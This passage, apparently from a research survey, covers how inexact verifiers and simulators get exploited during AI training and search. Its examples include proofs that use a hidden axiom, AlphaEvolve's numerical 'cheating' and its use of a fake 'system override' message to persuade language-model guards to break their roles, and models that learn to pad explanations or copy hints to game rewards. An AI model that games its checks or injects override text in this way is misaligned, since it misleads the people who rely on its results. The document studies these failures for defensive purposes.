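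Tan responded by having another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate exercises for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the English description, and for how much of the answer it gave away. Of 2,334 exercises from a wider collection, 1,149 passed this filter. On these, a version of the training that allowed up to four attempts with feedback from the verifier raised the share of programs that passed verification from 9.7% to 31.1%. The drop from the earlier figures doesn't measure how much of the first improvement was spurious, because the filter also removed easy exercises. The verifier is as exact as before, but the exercises it checks are now selected using an AI model's ratings, which can be wrong about whether a specification matches its description.

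### Proofs with a missing step

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, describe a case where the specification was fixed and the software around the kernel was at fault. They tested AI models that write Lean proofs on 659 problems from PutnamBench, a collection based on a university mathematics competition. Using 32 or 128 attempts per problem, they compared independent sampling of complete proofs with Monte Carlo tree search over proof plans, the method AlphaZero uses to choose moves. The search favoured plans that led to accepted proofs or that a critic model rated highly.

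Lean lets people mark a gap in a proof with a placeholder and fill it in later. It treats the placeholder as a special axiom that can prove anything, so software that grades proofs usually checks both that a proof compiles and that it contains no placeholder. Because of a fault in the software around the kernel, some proofs relied on the special axiom without a visible placeholder and passed both checks. Developers had documented the fault in an earlier version of Lean, and Vamshi and Yang confirmed that such proofs still passed in the version they used.

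To find these proofs, they had Lean list the axioms used in every proof that had compiled. The PutnamBench results changed considerably for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, one of the three models they tested.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Independent samples | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
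| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Increasing the number of independent samples from 32 to 128 seemed to solve five more problems, but the audit showed that it solved only one more. Tree search gained nine genuine solutions from the extra attempts, although it seemed to gain 17.

Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to the search method, and their results support this. At 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the solutions from independent sampling and 43% of those from tree search, though each figure comes from a single run. The audit found no false proofs from the other two models, and none from DeepSeek's model on the other three benchmarks. More search seems to yield more false proofs when a model already tends to produce them. Training models against verifiers with known faults could show whether training creates this tendency.

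The kernel correctly accepted these theorems as consequences of their axioms, but those axioms included one from which anything can be proved. The grading software treated the kernel's acceptance as proof from the standard axioms alone. Anyone who uses the kernel's verdict as a reward also needs to check the list of axioms, which takes one extra command. As Vamshi and Yang point out, this check doesn't independently verify the mathematics. It also doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the original competition problem.

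### An audit that overrides the verifier

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, train models to write a program for a fixed specification, together with the hints that the verifier needs. A model can consult the verifier and revise its work for up to 20 turns. During training, every submission also goes through two extra checks. One recovers the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, so a model can't make the task easier by weakening a clause. The other looks for instructions that tell the verifier to assume a claim without proving it.

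They also give partial credit, because the model learns nothing from a reward of 1 or 0 when every attempt fails. Before training, they count how many proof obligations of each kind a task has. A submission's partial credit is the weighted average of the fraction it proves of each kind. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety obligations, such as staying within the bounds of a list. Postconditions as a group have a weight of 1, and safety obligations as a group have a weight of 0.5. A submission that proves one postcondition and all four safety obligations gets (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.67.

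The final score adds 2 for a complete, honest proof, subtracts 1 for changing the specification, and subtracts 3 for assuming something that needed proof. This gives the following scores for the same task.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| One postcondition left unproved | 0.67 |
| The difficult postcondition deleted | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
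| The difficult postcondition assumed | 1 − 3 = −2 |

Partial credit is only a proxy for progress, since a program that satisfies most of its obligations may be no closer to a complete proof. The bonus for complete proofs limits the harm, because every complete proof scores at least 2 and no incomplete one scores more than 1. Ma and colleagues also fix the number of obligations in advance, so a model can't raise its score by adding and proving easy claims.

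The main experiments used a model with 35 billion parameters. On unseen tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, the share of programs that passed both the verifier and the audit rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. On SWE-Proof, whose tasks come from real Python projects, it rose from 56.3% to 100%. A second model, trained only to write hints for the verifier, helped on both sets of tasks. Without it, the shares after training were 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof.

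These percentages are probably a little high. Ma and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one that did best on the held-out tasks, so the regressional effect applies even if every verdict is correct.

They compared their reward with a simpler one that gave 1 for a program that passed and 0 otherwise. The simpler reward reached 71.0% on DafnyBench, against 93.5% for theirs. The difference shows the value of partial credit but is little evidence about the audit, since both rewards counted only sound proofs. They also tested the DafnyBench-trained model on programs in Rust, a language absent from the training, using a different verifier. Its success rate rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, which is better evidence that the model learned more than the quirks of a single verifier.

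The audit protects the specification from the model, but it doesn't show whether the specification was any good. That becomes harder for people to judge as tasks become more realistic. The median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof.

### When tests decide

SWE-Proof builds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. "Verified" here refers to human review, not formal proof. A model's fix counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. SWE-Proof adds a small program that represents the behaviour of a correct fix, along with a specification for that program. The verifier checks this small program, not the project's actual code.

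Ma and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the model had to supply both a verified program and a patch, a change to the project's code. They graded the patch with hidden tests. Before this stage of training, the model produced a fully verified program for 76.1% of unseen problems but a patch that passed the tests for only 59.6%. So for at least 16.5% of the problems, it proved the small program correct but submitted a patch that failed.

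Training with the hint-writing model raised the two figures to 88.1% and 72.5%. Without that model, verification improved from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the patches did not reliably improve. Writing a proof about a model of the code may help fix the code itself, but these results don't show that it does so consistently.

Correct patches can also fail tests. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, focusing on 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If SWE-Proof kept those tests, some patches that failed in Ma and colleagues' experiment may have been correct.

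A test that rejects correct solutions pushes a model towards whatever unstated detail it happens to require, whereas a gap in the tests lets bad programs through. A specification can have the first fault too if it requires something the user doesn't want, and a verifier will then enforce that requirement on every input.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. For someone who only wants a bug fixed, a correct patch remembered from training is as good as a new one, just as a proof copied from a textbook is still a proof. For someone measuring ability, the result is indicative in both cases, and a perfect checker wouldn't change that.

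The audit of SWE-bench Verified also shows how much work it takes to rely on tests. Reviewers had to examine the tests for each problem separately, because the soundness of one set does not show that the next is sound. Experts can review a proof kernel once and rely on that review for every proof it checks afterwards, but each new specification still needs review.

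## Exact simulators and simulators that only approximate

Running a program on a few test inputs leaves most of its behaviour unchecked, but for some tasks a single run shows everything the person setting the task wants to know. One example uses a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. If someone wants a starting pattern that keeps changing for at least 1,000 steps, a program can apply the rule 1,000 times and check whether the pattern has stopped changing. The cells don't represent anything outside the program, so the simulation is exact as long as the program applies the rule correctly.

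Other simulators model something physical, and calling one "exact" can mean either that it solves its equations correctly or that its equations describe the world accurately. A program can correctly calculate that a ball thrown at 30 metres per second, at 45 degrees to level ground, travels about 92 metres if there is no air. A real ball will land short of that because the equations leave out air resistance, and solving them more carefully won't fix the error.

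### Searching for a multiplication scheme

The search for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications is an example of a search with an exact evaluator. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices by the school method takes 8 multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the school method.

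In schemes of this kind, each multiplication combines a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix with a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of these products, so a candidate scheme is a table of weights. A program can check it by multiplying everything out and comparing the coefficients with those in the definition of matrix multiplication. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 must equal 1 and the rest 0. If they all match, this short calculation proves that the scheme works for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

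In 2022, Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaTensor, which used reinforcement learning to look for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. It found a scheme for 4×4 matrices that takes 47 multiplications, but only in an arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. The scheme is exactly right in that arithmetic but doesn't carry over to ordinary numbers, where a term that appears twice adds up instead of cancelling.

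AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, evolves programs that search for schemes (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluation function. For matrices, the starting program was a standard gradient-based search for tables of weights.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database and puts it in a prompt, together with its scores and some other programs for inspiration.
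3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program from several random starting points and rounds every weight it produces to the nearest integer or half-integer. It records the fewest multiplications the program achieved and how often it achieved them.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, which favours good programs but keeps some variety.

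The success rate in step 4 only guides the search, like the partial credit that Ma and colleagues gave for unfinished proofs. A program that achieves a high success rate in some useless way still has to produce a table of weights that passes the check.

The search found a scheme that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Nobody had improved on 49 in this setting for 56 years. The saving grows when the scheme is applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks. With ten levels, it multiplies matrices with about a million rows using 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts 54 matrix sizes on which DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38, improved on it for 14 and fell short of it for two.

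Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm for 4x4 matrices without trusting AlphaEvolve or DeepMind, because Novikov and colleagues published the weights and the 4,096 coefficients can be computed from them. The following month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) also reached 48, without complex numbers. This supports the number by a different method, but doesn't re-check AlphaEvolve's weights. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) similarly builds a benchmark from problems that are hard to solve but whose answers a deterministic program can check.

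The number of multiplications is itself the goal for someone who wants a scheme with few of them. It is a proxy for someone who wants a fast program, because speed also depends on additions and on moving data through memory. For example, AlphaEvolve gives the same score to all 3×3 schemes with 23 multiplications, but *A 60-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3x3 Matrix Multiplication* (2025) is about how few additions such a scheme can use.

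### What a tolerance lets through

Using a small tolerance instead of rounding in step 4 could have produced false records. Suppose someone wants to compute both pr and ps + qr from four numbers, p, q, r and s. An exact scheme needs three multiplications, but an approximate one needs only two, pr and (p + εq)(r + εs), where ε is a small constant. Subtracting the first product from the second and dividing by ε gives ps + qr + εqs, which is wrong only by εqs. With p = 2, q = 3, r = 5, s = 7 and ε = 0.001, the result is 29.021 instead of 29.

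A verifier that tolerates an error of 0.05 would accept this as a two-multiplication scheme on those numbers, and a search for the fewest multiplications would rank it above every correct scheme. A smaller ε would satisfy a stricter tolerance, but rounding the weights fixes the problem. A weight of 0.001 becomes 0, and the scheme then gives an answer that is wrong by a wide margin. However, rounding can also break correct schemes, such as those with weights of one third.

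In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ran into numerical loopholes when they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the problem setup instead of finding genuine solutions. One source was what they call a leaky verifier. A condition such as "this function is never negative" applies at every point, but the verifier may check only some points.

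Their first problem was to find how large a certain ratio of integrals could be. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and got an impossibly high score.

Suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by averaging its height at 100 evenly spaced points. If the curve has a height of 1 within a sliver of width 0.0001 around each of those points and 0 everywhere else, the program returns 1, but the true area is 0.01.

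Georgiev and colleagues could tell the scores were impossible partly because earlier work had proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411. Without a proved limit, a slightly inflated score could have passed for a discovery. If they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with bounded heights and fixed widths, which worked well on similar problems. A program can integrate these by adding up rectangles, so a search can't exploit gaps between the sample points.

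A score can also be wrong when all the data behind it are right. Another problem given to AlphaEvolve was to find how few triangles a very large graph (a set of points with edges joining some of the pairs) can have, given its share of the possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's share of possible triangles against its share of possible edges, joined the plotted points with straight lines, and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. AlphaEvolve soon achieved a smaller area than the one under the curve that mathematicians had already proved optimal.

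AlphaEvolve's graphs were real, but the straight lines between them passed through combinations of edges and triangles that no graph can have. A graph with half of the possible edges can have no triangles, and one with two-thirds of them can have as few as 22.2% of the possible triangles. Halfway between these graphs, the straight line is at 11.1%, but the proved minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve had placed its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the curve of minimums as possible.

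The fix was to replace each line with a provable bound. Deleting edges never adds triangles, and adding edges can raise the share of triangles at most three times as fast as the share of edges. In the example, the bound is 22.2% at the halfway point, which is much too high. But an estimate that is always too high can't make a set of graphs look better than it is, and it gets closer to the true value as the search fills in the gaps. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

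### Repairs and what they cost

Some problems can be checked exactly, so the scoring program needs no repair. AlphaEvolve found 112 points on a 64×64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, beating the previous record of 110. The squared distance between two grid points is always a whole number, so a program can check all 227,920 sets of three points without rounding.

For other problems, one can replace ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of digits, with slower arithmetic on exact fractions. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast verifier with ordinary arithmetic and a slow, more reliable one with fractions. Searching with the fast verifier and checking the finalists with the slow one would protect the final result, but the search may waste most of its time on candidates that only the fast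 verifier would accept.

Exact arithmetic can also restrict what the search can find. Georgiev and colleagues wanted arrangements of points and lines in which as many points as possible lie on the lines. To decide exactly whether a point lies on a line, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions. These restrictions exclude some arrangements, possibly including the best one. Similarly, when they looked for cylinders that all touch each other, they required every contact to lie within a cube 100 units wide. This stopped the search from exploiting numerical errors with nearly parallel cylinders, whose contacts can be extremely far away, but it also ruled out any genuine solution with a contact outside the cube.

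A tolerance is safe when a theorem sets how small the error has to be. The kissing problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. Its arrangement had tiny overlaps, but once their total was below about 10⁻²⁰, Georgiev and colleagues could use simple results to prove that an exact arrangement exists. No such theorem applies to the two-multiplication scheme above, because there is no exact scheme for it to approximate, however small its error gets.

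Another approach is to compute a bound that may understate a result but cannot overstate it. In one problem, the goal was to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Georgiev and colleagues estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's object at 1.84, but could guarantee only that it was at least 1.81. That was still larger than their estimates for the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

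In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) improve the upper limit on ω, the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying n×n matrices grows with n (roughly as n^ω). Earlier mathematicians had proved that any set of parameters satisfying a certain inequality gives an upper limit on ω. Dupont and colleagues searched for values for about 7 million parameters using ordinary arithmetic, partly with an optimiser that AlphaEvolve had improved, and then certified the solution with exact fractions. One quantity in the inequality has no formula, so they replaced it with a larger value that they could prove was large enough. This makes the inequality harder to satisfy, so it may reduce the improvement but can't make the limit false.

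They lowered the limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They did the certification themselves, so the result doesn't yet have the outside support that the 48-multiplication scheme has. It also concerns how the number of operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, so by itself it doesn't make any particular matrix faster to multiply.

Researchers can also score the winner again with a second program. In a problem about overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues computed the total area with a geometry library and then checked it by sampling many points. Sampling would expose a bug in the library, but sampling has errors too. With a million random points in a unit square, an estimate of an area near 0.1 is typically off by about 0.0003, so it couldn't confirm a smaller improvement. Two programs can also share a mistake. In the graph problem, a second program that also joined the points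 with straight lines would have confirmed the impossible score.

### Free energy in physics engines

Physics engines usually divide time into short steps and calculate each state from the one before, so they only approximate their own equations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve virtual creatures and programs. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures in a simulator that at first used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The method worked well for typical motion, but the creatures evolved ways of swimming that exploited its errors.

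A weight on a frictionless spring shows where the errors come from. Its energy should stay constant, but the Euler method multiplies it by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the length of the step and ω is now the speed of the oscillation in radians per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight with ω = 1 gains 1% in energy each second, which a researcher might never notice. A weight that oscillates ten times as fast gains 1% at every step, and after one second it has 2.7 times its initial energy. If evolution selects for speed, it will favour any creature that can move in a way that gains energy from this error.

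Halving the time step halves the rate at which the energy grows, but a weight that oscillates 1.4 times as fast restores the original rate. Better integration methods can remove this error, though a physics engine also has to approximate other things, such as collisions.

In another story from the same collection, the simulator saved computation by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The smallest creatures therefore got the least accurate physics, and evolution exploited that as well. The reassuring results about independent errors don't apply here, because the error depended on the number of cells, which the search controlled. Running the winning creature in a different physics engine would probably reveal whether it relies on the quirks of the first, but wouldn't reveal anything that both engines leave out.

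### Outside the simulator

Even with an exact evaluator, good results on the cases it runs don't guarantee good results on others. The goal in a 2025 olympiad problem is to cover an n×n grid with the fewest rectangular tiles while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. For n = 2025 the answer is 2,112, while an easy construction uses 4,048. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every n, but scored it only on perfect squares, such as 2025 = 45². The resulting program found the best tiling for every perfect square but was inconsistent on other values of n.

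With a physical task, the optimiser may never be able to test its solutions in real conditions. Suppose engineers optimise a robot's gait for speed in a simulator where a foot slips once the sideways force exceeds 0.9 times the downward force. Pushing harder makes the robot faster until the foot slips, so the fastest gait uses the full 0.9. On a real floor where the limit is 0.8, the robot slips at every step and may not get anywhere. A slower gait that never needs more than 0.5 works on both floors. The fastest gait has no safety margin because a margin doesn't improve the score. This would be true even if the simulator solved its equations perfectly.

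The engineers could instead score each gait on many simulated floors with different friction limits. The winning gait would then tolerate some error in the friction, but not necessarily a worn motor or a loose cable, unless the engineers varied those too.

Georgiev and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in 2025, between a model and a piece of software rather than a physical machine. In their logic puzzle, three doors hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, another always lies, and the third answers truthfully only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The player doesn't know which guard is which and can ask two yes/no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve quickly found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules.

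In the experiment, cheap language models played the guards. The perfect strategy won an average of $83 over the 36 possible arrangements of guards and prizes. Opening a door at random would win $70 on average, so the strategy had lost about two-thirds of its advantage. Its logic was sound, but it relied on convoluted questions about what a guard would say if asked something else, and the language models often answered these incorrectly.

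AlphaEvolve could keep evolving strategies against the actual guards. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The average eventually reached $110 when the strategy told the guards that a system override had suspended their roles and that they must now answer truthfully. This closed the gap in winnings, but the final strategy no longer solves the puzzle as stated, because it works only on guards who can be persuaded to break their rules.

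Repeated trials against the real system were possible here because the guards were software and each trial took few resources. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope because its loop depends on automatic scoring. For a robot or a chemical process, an optimiser will usually get far more simulated trials than real ones, so it has many chances to find the simulator's errors, with few real results to correct it.

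## Experiments that compare an exact measure with damaged copies

For some tasks, a program can compute the true score of every output, whereas true results are scarce for a robot or a chemical process. Researchers can use these tasks to test directly what an inexact measure does. They train one copy of a model on the true score and other copies on deliberately damaged versions of it. A program records the true score of every output throughout, but the copies trained on a damaged score never receive it. The copies start out identical, so any difference between them at the end must come from the measure or from chance, and repeated runs show how much is due to chance.

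### A learned stand-in for the truth

An early version of this design used a model's scores in place of an exact measure. OpenAI wanted to know how far it could safely optimise against a *reward model*, which is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Asking people to grade every answer would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one large "gold standard" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against those.

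The gold score rose and then fell. One of their methods, keeping the best of n answers, moves the model's answers log n − (n − 1)/n nats from its ordinary behaviour. They fitted a curve to results up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the distance in nats, the gain in gold score is d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that value, which is four times as many nats, so a gold score that peaked at 2 nats would lose its whole gain by 8 nats.

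Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Independent, normally distributed errors couldn't have made the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that some other kind of error was involved. They couldn't isolate it, because the smaller models' errors were whatever training produced. The gold standard was also a learned model, so the experiment had no exact measure.

### Explaining access decisions

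*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) replaces the gold model with an exact computation. The task concerns access policies, which are lists of rules for allowing or blocking requests, such as an AI agent's request to send an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and any earlier violations. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, so a program can work out the decision for every combination. The model receives a request, the policy and the decision, and writes a short explanation of the decision.

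The program also works out which features an explanation should cite. Suppose a policy blocks interns from sending anything to public websites and allows everything else. When it blocks a request, the role and the destination together settle the decision, whatever the other eight features are, but neither settles it alone. Such a set of features is called a *minimal sufficient reason*. To find all of them for a request, the program checks, for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features, whether changing the remaining features could change the decision.

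The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, less penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the share of one such reason that the explanation cites. An explanation that cites all three features that matter and five that don't has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 2 × 0.375 × 1/(0.375 + 1), or about 0.55.

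Every run started from the same 4-billion-parameter model, which had some preliminary training on the task. At each of 150 steps, the model wrote eight explanations of one decision, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. Arunkumar and colleagues then tested it on 96 decisions from four policies it hadn't trained on, where the starting model's true score was 0.731. They damaged the score in seven ways, and the table gives two results where they repeated a run with a different random seed.

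| Training score | Difference from the exact score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only how far the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks only that the explanation names the right decision | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | Misreads whether the explanation cites a feature, 5% of the time | 0.821 |
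| Noisy, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Coarse | Treats some related features as one | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | A language model, not a program, identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The exact runs reached an average of 0.871. When trained on the sufficiency score, the model learned to pad its explanations, because citing every feature is always enough to settle the decision. In the first of these runs, the sufficiency score on the test decisions reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. One explanation from the end of training cited eight features, but only three mattered. Its sufficiency score was a perfect 1, and its true score was 0.55. The explanations got slightly shorter during training, so a check on length would have missed the padding.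 Training on the recall-only score also led to padding, and ended with a recall-only score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

The outcome-only score failed differently. Almost every explanation gave the right decision, so all eight in a group usually got the same score, and training could not favour one over another. This happened on 137 of the 150 steps. The model learned very little, and its true score drifted to 0.714 while the outcome-only score stayed at or near 1.

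The coarse and stale scores did little or no harm. The stale score was much too low, at 0.619 late in one run that finished with a true score of 0.875, but it mostly ranked explanations correctly. The second coarse run is a partial exception because it finished 0.065 below the exact average, and Arunkumar and colleagues had set 0.05 as the limit for calling a score harmless. The coarse score treats the three features that describe a request's contents as one, so citing all three lowers the score no more than citing one. In this run, the average number of cited features rose from 4.0 to 5.4, which might be a mild form of padding.

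### Selection error

Arunkumar and colleagues generated explanations of known quality for 60 decisions. Some cited exactly the right features. Others cited half of them, all ten features, only irrelevant features or no features, or named the wrong decision. *Selection error* is the probability that the damaged score ranks the worse of two explanations higher when their true scores differ. A tie counts as half an error, so an exact score has a selection error of 0 and a coin toss has one of 0.5.

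Calculating selection error does not require training a model. The same test shows whether the damaged score is too high or too low on average, and a short trial run shows how often all eight explanations get the same score.

| Training score | Selection error | Average score | Steps without a signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | Too high | 68, 51 | Padding |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | Too high | 75 | Padding |
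| Outcome-only | 0.453 | Too high | 137 | Almost no learning |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | Too low | 0, 0 | Worse explanations, no padding |
| AI judge | 0.090 | Too low | 26 | No measurable harm |
| Stale | 0.066 | Too low | 16, 4 | No measurable harm |
| Coarse | 0.036 | Too high | 9, 12 | Little or no harm |

The recall-only score and the score with 15% noise had almost the same selection error, and their final true scores were similar. But optimising the recall-only score did the damage in half as many effective steps, and that score's final value was nearly perfect. The noisy score ended below the true score, so a developer watching it would at least have had a reason to investigate.

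Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for *damage*, how far below the exact average a run finishes. They multiply the selection error by the share of steps that gave a signal, and by 1.81 if the score is too high on average or 0.77 if it is too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because they chose the constants to fit these runs and took these measurements of selection error after the runs had finished.

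When the experiment was repeated with different software, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 for a sufficiency run that lost 0.084. In all ten such comparisons, some of which used a second base model, the sufficiency run finished below its exact control, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. In the seven comparisons that used the original base model, the exact runs averaged about 0.80, down from 0.87, and the sufficiency runs about 0.72, up from 0.65. Neither the number of trained parameters nor their numerical precision explained the smaller gap, and its cause remains unknown.

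The kinds of failure did recur. Before the recall-only run in this second round, Arunkumar and colleagues recorded a prediction that the model would pad its explanations and lose more than 0.05. The model cited 2.85 more features than the exact control and lost 0.122. This is better evidence for selection error than the formula is, because the prediction was made before the run.

Selection error can only reflect the outputs somebody thought to test. This test set included explanations that cite all ten features, so its designers had thought of padding. Without those explanations, the sufficiency score would probably have looked much safer.

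In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, using an exact verifier to which they had deliberately added errors. Random errors at moderate rates only slowed learning. But when the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" was less harmful, because a model can put that word in front of a correct calculation. Such a collapse can occur even if the verifier accepts very few wrong answers at the start of training. Selection error would not have revealed the danger either, unless the test set included answers containing "python".

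### What the exact runs add

In the exact runs, the training score and the true score were the same number, so they couldn't diverge on the explanations the model was training on. The model's average gain of 0.14 on the 96 test decisions is more informative. Those decisions came from new policies, where the model could have got worse while improving on its training policies, so the gain shows that the model learned the task from the exact score.

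An exact score doesn't guarantee that training works. Arunkumar and colleagues first used a recipe with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of each update, and one run trained on the exact score fell to 0.401 in a small test. Because the model got worse on the measure it was optimising, this was a failure of the optimiser rather than a case of Goodhart's law.

The score is also an exact measure only of which features an explanation cites. In one explanation from the run with 30% noise, the model writes that no blocking rule matched and then that one of the rules blocks the request. The explanation cites seven features, of which three matter, so its precision is 3/7. With full recall, its true score is 0.60, and the contradiction does not lower it. Selecting for explanations that make sense would require a measure that covers more than the cited features.

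Each run involved only 1,200 explanations, and an attempt to train a model with 8 billion parameters ran out of memory. The coarse and stale scores might do more harm under stronger optimisation. In one policy, leaving out the most important rule changes the decision for about 10% of all requests, and longer training could teach a model the wrong reasons for those decisions.

A more capable model might also exploit flaws that a weaker one can't. The second base model lost only 0.017 with the sufficiency score at first, and then lost 0.087 after more preliminary training, which raised its exact control from 0.672 to 0.764. But making the original base model more capable in the same way didn't clearly increase the damage.

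For these reasons, the experiment doesn't show that any of the scores would be safe under unlimited optimisation. The argument that an exact score would be safe, given coverage and integrity as well, rests on logic, and a 150-step run can add very little to it.

### Checking only the last two digits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a verifier that ignores most of the answer, whereas the sufficiency score depended on the whole explanation. The model receives six digits and a rule for replacing each one with two digits, so the answer has twelve digits. An answer is correct only if all twelve are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint in which the last two digits are right and at least one of the others is wrong, so the model can pass by copying the hint.

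The model had half a billion parameters. After preliminary training, the verifier accepted 69.5% of its answers, and 30.5% of all its answers were correct. After 20 rounds of training on the verifier's verdicts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% of all its answers were correct. The final figures are averages over five runs, all of which showed the same pattern.

The verifier rewards a correct answer and a copied hint equally, but copying wins partly because whichever kind of answer is already more common among the accepted ones gets reinforced more often. At the start, 56% of the accepted answers were wrong. Moya and colleagues varied this share in a simpler simulation. When it started at 10%, correctness rose along with acceptance. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The starting share isn't the only factor, because learning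 to produce one kind of answer can also make another kind more or less likely.

The preliminary training had included examples of copied hints, so the experiment shows that training can amplify an exploit the model has already learned, but not that the model would have found it without those examples.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the verifier's training record alone. Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same verifier even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training leaves the same record. Any alarm based on this record would go off equally often for both tasks. Telling them apart requires some other information about which answers are correct.

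Moya and colleagues supplied this information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct, and adjusted each training step to make wrong answers less likely. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's final answers were correct. When they audited a random quarter, 95.2% were correct, and the average number of audits per run fell from 293 to 72. The fully audited runs come close to training on the exact measure, because the verifier never rejects a correct answer and the audits catch every wrong answer it accepts. The audits were always right, and any accepted answer could be audited. They leave imperfect audits to future work.

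### Searching for flaws before training

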